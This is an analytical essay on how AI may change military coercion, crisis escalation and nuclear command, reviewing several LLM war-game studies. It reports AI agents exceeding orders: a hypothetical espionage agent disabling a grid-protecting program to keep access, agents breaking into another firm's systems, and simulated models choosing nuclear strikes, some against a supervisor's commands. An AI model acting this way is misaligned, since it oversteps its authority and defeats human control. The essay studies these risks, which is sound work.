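The Iran war supports this view less than it seems to. Missiles that Iran had spent decades developing damaged the radar plane and five refuelling aircraft. Iran's hold over world oil comes from geography, which other weak states can't copy. Iran also could not prevent 13,000 strikes. In July, *The End of American Military Dominance* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) described Iran as appearing to have come out ahead, but five months later Iran was still under blockade and asking for its frozen money.

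Anyone who copies a model also needs computers to run it. Scharre compares computing power to factories in the industrial age and wants the United States to keep advanced chips from China. An armed group might run one good model on a few machines, while a great power might run a million copies at once. Weaker states may therefore catch up in drones sooner than in work that requires many copies, such as reading every intercepted message.

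AI could help strong states do more damage and weak states resist better. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, expects military AI to make forces more lethal and to spread. Coercion would then fail about as often as before, but both sides would suffer greater losses.

### Data, judgement and opponents who adapt

Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, doubt that AI will transform war as much as enthusiasts expect. In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a launcher. Judgement means deciding how much each outcome is worth. As AI makes prediction easier, good data and human judgement should become more valuable because they are used with it, just as cheaper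 bread raises the demand for butter.

They expect AI to do best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics. If goals are clear but data are poor, machines will make mistakes with high confidence, such as firing at the wrong people. People and machines have to work together where data are plentiful but goals are disputed, as in much intelligence work. Strategy lacks both good data and clear goals. Coercion is in the same category, because wars between states are rare, each differs from the last, and an opponent hides how much it would endure.

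Opponents also adapt. Goldfarb and Lindsay write that if AI becomes good at solving one problem, a clever adversary will change the problem. They also expect adversaries to corrupt the data that AI relies on and to attack alliances and public support, so that wars drag on without a clear result. Their forecast, published more than five years before the war with Iran, is one of the better ones in the field. Iran could not win in the air, so it moved the contest to shipping, where finding another thousand targets was little help.

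Their view of what machines can do is more dated, because they treated AI mainly as statistical prediction, and current models write plans, computer code and arguments. Pruet and colleagues consider it an open question whether AI will surpass people at strategy and negotiation. If it does, a government could ask a model which assurance its opponent would trust, and might get a better answer than its diplomats could give. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, accepts that AI will improve planning and short-term forecasts but thinks nobody can rely on it for judgement.

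Part of the sceptical argument holds no matter how good AI models become. A model can estimate what Iran would accept, but the American government still has to decide whether it wants an end to all enrichment or only a smaller stockpile. If outsiders cannot tell which one Washington is demanding, Iran may not be able to either, and it cannot comply with a demand it does not understand.

### Whether leaders become readier to fight

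AI could make war more frequent without making coercion more successful, if leaders expect to lose few of their own people. National security experts interviewed by Pruet and colleagues warned that AI could lower the political cost of war and make "riskless warfare" seem normal.

Older research partly supports this worry. The political scientist John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties rose tenfold. On that pattern, support falls as much when casualties rise from 10 to 100 as when they rise from 1,000 to 10,000, so a leader who fights a war with very few casualties avoids most of this loss of support. However, the pattern comes from two long ground wars fought with conscripts and may not apply to a short air campaign.

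Voters also notice effects of war other than casualties. The war with Iran killed few Americans but closed a route on which much of the world's oil supply depends. In November Trump called further attacks "highly unlikely" if Tehran made progress. Salem (2026), in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, notes that Trump said this shortly after his party's heavy losses in the midterm elections. The timing is consistent with Trump having come to see the war as politically damaging, though it does not prove that the war lost him votes.

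Wars that are easy to start may be hard to end. Scharre told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that "politically, people will have to suffer and die for wars to end". Al Majalla's *Iran and the new arithmetic of war* similarly suggests that war fought from a distance may be easier to contemplate but also more prone to deadlock. If AI halved the monthly cost of a war but the war lasted three times as long, the total cost would rise by half, and a leader who looked only at the first month would wrongly expect to save money.

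Low casualties can also weaken the legal checks on a leader. American law requires the president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves them. In 2011, when American aircraft and drones were bombing Libya, the Obama administration argued that the limit did not apply, partly because the operation had caused no significant American casualties and involved no ground troops. A president who fights mainly with machines could make the same argument about a much larger war. A legislature that wanted a say in such wars would need a rule based on the force the country uses, regardless of the country's own casualties.

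## How AI could make a crisis escalate

Escalation is an increase in the violence or extent of a conflict. It can be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental, depending on what the escalating side intended. A leader may start a war expecting it to be limited, with few losses, but the other side may hit back harder than expected, and the first side may then respond with even greater force.

Escalation is deliberate when a government does something it knows its opponent will regard as a serious step. In 1917 Germany let its submarines sink neutral ships around Britain, although it expected the United States to enter the war as a result. Escalation is inadvertent when a government intends an act but its opponent sees it as more serious than the government intended. In autumn 1950 American-led forces advanced through North Korea towards the Chinese border. Washington expected China to stay out,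 but China saw the advance as a threat and attacked. Escalation is accidental when nobody in authority wanted the act. In August 1940 German bombers that had probably lost their way hit central London, which Hitler had forbidden. Britain bombed Berlin the next night, and two weeks later Germany was bombing London on purpose.

| Route | What the acting side meant to do | How AI could contribute |
|---|---|---|
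| Deliberate | Escalate | Cheaper first strikes, advice that favours force, overconfidence |
| Inadvertent | Take a smaller step than the other side perceived | Misread signals, less time to check them, systems that react to each other |
| Accidental | Nothing of the kind | Malfunctions, agents that exceed their instructions |

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Overconfidence could therefore lead two governments into a confrontation that both expect to win. One might also be wrong about its own forces because the other had secretly broken into its networks.

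### The fear of a surprise attack

Schelling pointed out that the fear of a first strike can become a motive for launching one. Suppose a country would lose 100 units if it were struck first, 40 if it struck first, and nothing if peace held. If it thinks the other side will attack with probability *p*, its expected loss from waiting is 100*p*, so it does better to strike once *p* is above 40%.

If AI cuts the loss from striking first to 20, for example by finding more of the opponent's missile launchers before they can fire, the threshold falls to 20%. In general, the threshold is the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck. A country can therefore raise its own threshold by making itself harder to hurt. If it spreads out its aircraft so that it would lose only 50 in a surprise attack, and it would still lose 40 by striking first, it should wait until *p* reaches 80%.

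The danger grows when both sides make the same calculation. Suppose one side puts the chance of an attack at 25%. It waits if its threshold for striking first is 40%, but strikes if the threshold is 20%. In the second case, an opponent that can work this out should expect an attack almost for certain, so it has a reason to strike even sooner, although neither side wanted a war. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states "quick on the trigger", so the new capability doesn't have to exist to be dangerous.

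Warning software affects a leader's estimate of *p*. Suppose a program detects 90% of real preparations for an attack and gives a false alarm on 5% of other days. In a quiet month, a leader who thinks there is a 1% chance of attack should raise that to about 15% after an alarm. In a crisis, a leader who starts at 10% should raise it to about 67%, which is above both thresholds. So a false alarm that would do no harm in a quiet month could start a war during a crisis.

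The example considers only striking or waiting. A government has other options, such as moving its forces to safety or telephoning the other side, but they take time.

### Less time to decide

When President Kennedy's advisers first met about the missiles in Cuba, most of them leaned towards an air strike. They had six days to argue in secret before he announced a blockade. Security leaders interviewed by Pruet and colleagues warned that AI could leave less time for such decisions.

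AI can also give leaders more time to think, but each side has good reason to speed up, and if both do, both can end up with less time than before. Suppose leaders have 12 hours to respond to an opponent's move, and their staff need eight of them to work out what is happening. If AI cuts the staff work to one hour, the leaders have 11 hours to think instead of four. But if the opponent uses AI to plan its next move within three hours, the leaders have only two.

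Automated systems can also react to each other faster than people notice. In 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs pushed a book about flies above $23 million, which neither seller wanted, because each program set its price by multiplying the other's. Suppose two armed forces used software that answered every move with one 20% larger. After ten moves the response would be about six times the original. Leaders would have more than a week to step in if the software made one move a day, but only ten minutes if it made one a minute.

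Speed also makes signals harder to read. Navies show restraint partly by holding back, for example by keeping their ships at a distance. If an unmanned boat turns towards a destroyer, the destroyer's captain can't tell whether an admiral ordered the turn or the boat's software responded wrongly to a wave, and may have only seconds to decide which it was.

### Acts that nobody ordered

Accidents do not have to escalate. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed missile that landed in Pakistan. India admitted the mistake two days later and eventually dismissed three officers, and Pakistan did not retaliate. The missile had killed nobody, the two countries were not in a crisis, and India's explanation was believable.

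An AI agent's mistake could be harder to explain. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, no state had ordered the intrusion, but a victim might have blamed one. A state's own agents could also exceed their orders. Suppose an intelligence service tells an agent to copy files from a power company, and the agent disables a program to keep its access. The program also protects the grid, so the power fails, and the victim takes the failure for sabotage. The agent's records might show that nobody ordered it to disable the program, but the state would have to admit to the espionage to publish them.

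Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that the speed, autonomy and unpredictability of military AI create routes to escalation that traditional deterrence may not address well. Deterrence works by influencing someone's decision to act, so it cannot prevent an act that nobody decided on. A government could reduce the risk by keeping its AI agents out of new networks during a crisis, but a crisis is when it most wants intelligence.

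### Early war games with language models

Researchers use simulations to study how language models might behave in a real crisis between great powers. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had one model at a time play all eight countries in an invented world for 14 simulated days. The countries chose among 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers scored each action on a scale from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

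All five models escalated at the start, even in a scenario with no initial conflict, and built up their armed forces. Some escalation scores rose by more than half in a single turn. Nuclear attacks were rare. In the neutral scenario, they made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions and none of GPT-4's. Training made a large difference, as a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm chose nuclear attacks about 7% of the time.

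*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, in a war game where Chinese militia boats confront an American aircraft carrier group near Taiwan. The players first set rules for a new AI-enabled weapon, then learned that it had misfired and killed Chinese crew members, an example of accidental escalation. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but GPT-4 matched them on only ten and GPT-4o on nine. The models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the new weapon for automated targeting.

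The models did worse at imitating disagreement. Changing the players from pacifists to aggressive sociopaths in the prompt made no significant difference, and the simulated discussions had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". A leader who asked such a model to simulate a debate would hear few objections. The experts also had a weakness, in that their choices did not change significantly when the weapon was less accurate.

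Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, partially replicated the eight-country game with a small model from Mistral and questioned how alarming the first results were. Telling the model to write privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57%, and making its output less random cut it by 48%. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security were premature.

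That conclusion goes further than the evidence, which comes from one small model and ten runs per setting. The replication also did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their goals. If fewer than 50 words can make a model more peaceful, a hawkish official could probably make it more aggressive just as easily. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study of 12 later models that again found catastrophic choices, including nuclear strikes launched in defiance of a supervisor's commands, and better reasoning did not prevent them.

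### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played every other model six times and a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal of what it intended to do and an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions described in words, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and cities. Every nuclear-level action, even a nuclear warning, carried a 5 to 15% risk of an accident that made it one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

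Payne reports battlefield nuclear use in 95% of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. The 95% may be slightly too high, because it seems to count every action above a certain step, and two of those steps are threats rather than strikes. Payne told Axios that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). A side reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game, and the other two cases were accidents that followed less extreme nuclear choices by GPT-5.2.

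No model used any of the eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, or in about 7% of choices. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Deadlines had the most striking effect. Nine games had no deadline beyond a 40-turn limit, and 12 had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four games against other models and crossed the threshold for nuclear use in 17% of its games. With a deadline, it won six of eight and crossed the threshold in every one. In one game it mostly held back for 18 turns. Gemini predicted a conventional attack based on this pattern, but GPT-5.2 chose multiple nuclear strikes.

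The models also misread each other's signals. At low levels of violence, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but at higher levels they usually went further. GPT-5.2 interpreted this as poor self-control, whereas Payne thinks it was a strategy. A government could make the same mistake about an opponent whose decisions AI had shaped.

### How much the rules explain

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more severe action on a turn generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. According to the briefings, backing down would drive allies away. According to one, failing to strike first meant certain destruction, which puts *p* close to 100% in the surprise-attack example. On the last turn before a deadline, losing troops in a nuclear exchange could no longer affect the result. A model that followed these instructions had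 little reason to make concessions.

The three models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules alone can't explain their behavior. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, which makes the effect of the deadlines less certain.

A simpler experiment supports it, however. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had pairs of models choose in each round between attacking and doing nothing. When the players did not know how many rounds there would be, 65% of games ended in war. When they knew there would be ten, every game did. Game theory predicts this result, because in the last round neither side has later rounds to lose by attacking, so both attack. Since both expect this, neither gains by waiting in the ninth round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.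 Letting the players send messages reduced the share of games ending in war to 42.5%, although nothing forced them to keep their promises. But Chupilkin's game makes war more tempting than Schelling's example does, because a player does best by attacking an opponent who does nothing, and second best when neither attacks.

Two other experiments used GPT-5.2 as an adviser instead of a leader. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, put single questions to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the questions about crises, the model advised a real nuclear-armed state and chose one of five options. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power on the final move of a board game. The opponent could not retaliate, and launching a nuclear strike guaranteed victory.

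| Experiment | GPT-5.2's role | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis game without a deadline | Leader | Crosses the threshold for nuclear use in 17% of games |
| Crisis game with a deadline | Leader | Crosses it in 100% of games |
| Single question about a crisis | Adviser | Recommends nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Board game against a defenceless opponent | Adviser | Launches in 93 to 100% of runs |

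Game length explains part of the difference, because a long game offers many chances to choose a nuclear strike. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of all games would include it, which is still far below 95%. The rest probably comes from the instructions, the invented payoffs and the game format. Touchent used a game partly because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use.

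The language used can also affect whether a model launches a strike. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a strike in 93% of runs in English but only 17% in Japanese. Its reasoning in Japanese often mentioned the moral cost of a strike, although the prompt did not. Five of the other models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

Developers have since replaced these models, so the percentages are a poor guide to what current ones would do. The more lasting finding is that how restrained or aggressive a model is depends on how it was instructed. An armed force would have to test the exact system it planned to use, with its own prompts and documents.

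### Advising and deciding

Most of the war games let models act, but a government would more likely ask them for advice. Rivera and colleagues expected using models only as advisers to be safer, though they warned that over-reliance on the advice could leave the model making the decisions in practice.

A model's advice can also change when the same question is repeated. Jensen and colleagues asked each crisis question five times, and the models gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. In 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. An official who already wanted to make a threat could keep asking until the model recommended one. If ten officials used the same model, their agreement might reflect the model's tendencies rather than ten separate judgements.

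The models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22% of answers, depending on the model, and nuclear use far less often. They were also more aggressive when advising some countries than others, choosing a nuclear threat or strike in an average of 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this gap may reflect real differences in strategy rather than bias. But if American officers used such a model to predict North Korea's behaviour and it exaggerated the danger, they would overestimate *p* and be more willing to strike first.

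The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether the models give more aggressive advice than officials would. It also offers no option to ask for more information or consult an ally, which a sensible adviser would often suggest first.

### How AI could calm a crisis

Better warning can reduce the fear of surprise attack as well as increase it. With the warning program described above, a day without an alarm lowers a worried leader's estimate of the chance of an attack from 10% to about 1%. Quiet days would far outnumber alarms, so the program would usually be reassuring. If AI also reduced false alarms, leaders would be frightened without cause less often.

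AI could help to distinguish an exercise from an attack by tracking details other than the number of tanks. In January 2022, American officials noticed one such detail: Russia was moving blood supplies towards Ukraine, which suggested more than an exercise. Rendall and colleagues add that very capable AI might be less prone to the emotions and errors of judgement that make people misread an opponent. An official could also ask a model how the other side might interpret a statement before making it, though the inconsistent answers in the benchmark are a reason to treat the reply as only one possibility. All this could help prevent wars that neither side wanted, but it would not stop a government that had already decided to attack.

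Unmanned weapons give leaders another way to avoid escalation, because there is less pressure to retaliate when no one has been killed. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved a strike in response and then called it off, saying that killing about 150 people was not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found that players in war games retaliated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft.

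States may also take more risks with drones, and their opponents may be more willing to shoot them down. Suppose losing a crewed aircraft leads to retaliatory strikes 30% of the time and losing a drone only 5% of the time. If a state loses ten drones where it would have lost one crewed aircraft, the chance of at least one round of strikes rises to about 40%.

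## AI and nuclear weapons

Nuclear command and control is the system of sensors, communications, people and procedures a state uses to detect a nuclear attack and order nuclear use. Satellites and radars sense a possible attack, and officers assess whether it is real. Networks carry warnings to a leader, who decides whether to launch, and carry any order to the crews who carry it out. In a crisis, all these steps may have to happen within minutes. American policy allows the president to launch on warning, before enemy missiles land, which could leave less than 20 minutes to decide, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

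### Where AI enters the chain

The public evidence of AI is strongest in sensing. American early-warning systems already detect and track launches with some automation. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. For assessment, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit is planning software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and highlight connections analysts might miss.

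AI helps to protect communications networks from hackers. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, cite this as an example of continuing work but say that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence and office work. The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to its mission. The two accounts are compatible because he was talking about analysing large streams of data, which can be done without giving AI a role in launch orders.

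AI could also influence the decision to use nuclear weapons. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, warns that a president might receive a list of counterstrikes drawn up by algorithms. The president would still choose, but someone with ten minutes to decide is unlikely to think of options beyond those listed. There is no public evidence that any state lets AI launch nuclear weapons.

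AI can affect nuclear decisions even if it is kept out of the launch system. The Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command networks, so an opponent who hacked a network to disrupt a conventional war might appear to be preparing a nuclear strike. Access to an opponent's nuclear network is also tempting. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which many of the players who could exploit a weakness in the other side's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21% of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack.

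### What Dead Hand did

The Soviet Union came closest to automating a nuclear launch. Its Perimeter system, better known as Dead Hand, left the final decision to a person, despite its reputation as a doomsday machine that would have fired by itself. Once Soviet officials had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost its link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a duty officer in a protected bunker, on the assumption that the leaders were dead. The officer then had to decide whether to fire.

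The system determined who held launch authority, but a person decided whether to use it. That person, in a bunker under nuclear attack with no superior to consult, might have had little real choice. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call the system fundamentally defensive because its purpose was to guarantee retaliation. It may even have made a hasty launch less likely, since a leader who trusted it had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning.

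Two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued since 2019 that the United States may need its own version, based on AI. Hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave less time to respond, so a surprise attack might destroy the command system before anyone could order retaliation. Very few scholars agree. Even those who see benefits in nuclear AI generally want a person to decide whether to launch.

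### Why giving up control can strengthen a threat

Dead Hand protected a state against a first strike. A state could also use automation for aggression, by seizing territory and threatening nuclear attack on anyone who intervenes. A nuclear-armed opponent would normally doubt such a threat, since a human leader would fear retaliation.

Schelling compared these contests to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can win, because only the other driver can still prevent the crash. A computer programmed to launch has the same effect as the missing wheel, because it would launch regardless of the consequences.

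The effect could be large under the inequality for coercion, (*r* − *c*) × *H* > *S*. Suppose a nuclear strike would do the target 1,000 units of harm and giving way would do it 30. If the target sees a 2% chance that a human leader would fire, the expected harm from defiance is 20, less than the 30 from giving way, so it resists. If it sees a 50% chance that a machine would fire, the expected harm is 500, and it yields. The machine also provides the assurance that a threat needs, as long as it fires only if the target defies the threat.

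### British MPs and the public under nuclear threat

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this reasoning on 117 British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read a scenario set in 2030, in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In the ambiguous version, he says only that Russia could detect such an attack. In the explicit version, he says Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon in response, at targets in Britain and other European countries. In the automated version, he adds that AI will launch the weapon without further orders if early-warning systems detect a NATO attack.

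Everyone read the ambiguous version first. Members of the public then read one of the other two, while the MPs read both in random order. After each version, participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether they would support crossing it.

Being explicit made the threat more effective. In the first public sample, 35% thought nuclear use more likely than not after the ambiguous threat and 56% after an explicit one. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. The additional effect of automation was less consistent:

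| Sample | Belief that Russia would fire | Support for crossing the line | Fear of accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public (2023) | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public (2024) | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs (2024) | No significant difference | 9 points lower | No significant difference |

Participants in the first sample read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Among them, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line under the automated threat, compared with 11% under the explicit threat without automation. Schwartz and Horowitz then removed the sentence about the final decision to make the test harder, and the difference in willingness to yield was no longer statistically significant.

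The MPs' answers are the most puzzling, because they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether or not a machine would decide, yet were less willing to defy the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that the results are somewhat inconsistent and suggest two explanations. The MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate for an unfamiliar system that nobody could bargain with, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that voters would more readily forgive them for backing down to a machine.

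Nine points among 117 MPs is only about ten people, and answering a survey is very different from abandoning an ally. The 2026 article says that automated threats "were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down", but only the first public sample clearly supports both claims. It is safer to conclude that automation might help a coercer somewhat, which is still worrying if a reckless leader believes it.

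The threats also caused a public backlash. Explicit threats, whether automated or not, made people see Russia as more dangerous, raised support for much higher defence spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Automation did not significantly strengthen these effects, possibly because any explicit threat already caused high alarm. A larger British defence budget would take years to hurt Russia, whereas Russia would benefit at once if NATO stayed out of Estonia, so a leader focused on the short term might accept the backlash.

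### Accidents, proof and overrides

Accidents endanger the state that automates its nuclear launches as well as its target. If an automated Russian system had a 0.1% chance each day of mistaking something for a NATO attack, the chance of a false launch over a 30-day crisis would be about 3%. Russia would then face retaliation even though NATO had complied with its demands. Fear of an accident can make the target give way, as in Schelling's example of two climbers on one rope, but it may also persuade the coercing state's generals not to switch the system on.

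The target also has to believe the system exists. Missiles are visible in satellite images, but a computer with authority to launch them looks like any other computer. A leader could therefore announce an automated system without building it, and a sensible opponent would suspect this. Publishing the software might prove the system was real, but would also help enemies hack it. In the experiments, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had turned the system on, which removed a doubt that real governments would probably have.

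An override creates a similar problem. Any leader who wanted to survive would want a secret way to stop the launch, and if the target thinks one exists, the automated threat is only as credible as a threat from the human who could use it. The weaker result in the second public sample fits this argument, though that change in wording was small and the estimate imprecise. To avoid the problem, a state would have to give up the override and prove that it had done so, which would be hard for a leader to accept with a nuclear war at stake.

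### Finding submarines

AI could also undermine deterrence without affecting any launch system, by helping an attacker find the weapons meant for retaliation. Missile submarines are the hardest of these to find. Pruet and colleagues apply their scenario of tenfold faster research to the twelve Columbia-class missile submarines that the United States is building to serve for decades. If the speed-up came by 2030, undersea sensing would be fifty years beyond the level planners would have expected at the end of the last submarine's service, before that submarine had even gone on its first patrol.

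One possible way to find submarines is to detect the slight disturbance their metal hulls cause in the Earth's magnetic field. AI can help separate that disturbance from background noise and combine it with other signals. AI might also help chemists discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea. As of February 2026, nobody had confirmed such a discovery.

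A submarine is hard to detect magnetically from far away because the magnetic disturbance it causes weakens with the cube of distance. A detector has to be 1,000 times as sensitive to reach ten times as far, but the extra range would greatly reduce the number of detectors an attacker needs. Covering a million square kilometres of ocean would take about 320,000 detectors if each covered a circle with a radius of one kilometre, and about 3,200 if the radius were ten kilometres. These figures ignore depth and magnetic noise, both of which make the search harder.

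To escape retaliation, an attacker has to find every submarine, because a single survivor can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. If the attacker finds each of a state's *n* submarines at sea with independent probability *p*, and sinks every one it finds, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − *p*ⁿ. With eight submarines and a probability of 0.5, at least one survives 99.6% of the time. At 0.9 the figure is 57%, so even a very good search method would leave the attacker with worse than even odds of escaping retaliation.

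Those reassuring figures assume that the submarines' chances of being found are independent. A lucky detection in one patrol area does not make detection in another much more likely, but a new sensor could work against all eight submarines at once. In the extreme case, 0.5 is the chance that one new method works against the whole fleet. The chance that at least one submarine survives is then 50%, and building eight more would not improve it.

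In a milder case, suppose there is a 10% chance that the attacker has a secret breakthrough that lets it find each submarine 99% of the time, and that without one it finds each about 45% of the time. The average chance of finding each submarine is still 50%, but the chance of losing the whole fleet rises from 0.4% to about 9%. A fleet of identical submarines therefore provides less protection than one would expect from its size. Missiles on lorries and aircraft would help, because a sensor that finds submarines does not find them, although AI can also search satellite images for launchers on land.

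An attacker would still have to track every submarine continuously and destroy them all within minutes. Submarine designers can use AI too, to make hulls quieter or build better decoys. But if better tracking makes a government even suspect that its submarines are visible, it may build more warheads, launch earlier in a crisis or give lower-ranking officers authority to fire. It might also take Lowther and McGiffin's proposal for automated retaliation more seriously.

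### Better warning and more time

The best argument for using AI in nuclear command is that it could prevent false alarms. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the warning was a computer error and did not report an attack. Agahi describes software that could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect unusual readings from a faulty sensor. Such software might have caught the error before it reached Petrov.

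AI could also give a president a few more minutes to think by assessing a warning faster. A secure second-strike force gives far more time, because a leader whose submarines will survive an attack can wait to see whether anything explodes. Faster software helps most when a state has already decided that it cannot wait.

A model can learn from thousands of missile tests, but not from real nuclear attacks, because nobody has launched a nuclear missile at another country. It may also lack the political context that Petrov relied on when he reasoned, in part, that the United States would not begin a war with only a handful of missiles. Another officer in his position might trust the machine over his own judgment. The Soviets also had a computer program, VRYAN, that estimated the risk of an American first strike. They fed it mostly data that confirmed their fears, and its results contributed to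 a nuclear scare over a NATO exercise later in 1983.

Combining data from different sensors in one program can also remove a safeguard. Suppose satellites and radars each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same day about once in a million days, or 2,700 years. If one program interprets both and falsely reports an attack on one day in 10,000, leaders will see a convincing false alarm about every 27 years. Engineers could avoid this by using AI on each sensor separately and having officers compare the results.

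### What governments have promised

The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The 2024 statement matters because it brought in China, but it covers less. Under the 2024 statement, AI could detect an attack, judge it to be real and recommend a response, as long as a person gave the order. The 2022 promise also covers actions critical to informing that person's decision, although it does not define control.

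The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet from an American pressure group, lists statements by seven of the nine nuclear-armed states on human control of nuclear weapons use. The Trump administration repeated the American commitment in May 2026. Russia told the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces. India has said that nuclear decisions will remain under human control, and Pakistan has urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse the principle.

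Israel and North Korea are missing from the list. Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, which makes a public promise about them awkward. North Korea adopted a law in 2022 that is close to the opposite of a pledge. It provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system, although "automatic" may refer to standing orders to officers rather than software.

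Most of the states that accept the principle of human control have resisted a UN text on it. In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution proposed by Mexico, the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies to that effect. *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) gives the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among the eight opponents at the committee stage. The resolution covers the whole command system, so it would apply to more secret software than a promise about launch alone.

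A newer understanding between Washington and Beijing is broader but vaguer. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A person can be "involved" without being in control, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Perry World House, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments readily disavow an algorithm that launches weapons but have not formally renounced one.

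### Turning promises into procedures

Governments have not agreed what human control means in practice. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, says the lack of shared definitions hinders progress. An earlier SIPRI paper, *Advancing Governance at the Nexus* (2025), suggests that states discuss exactly how much control they require and set clear red lines.

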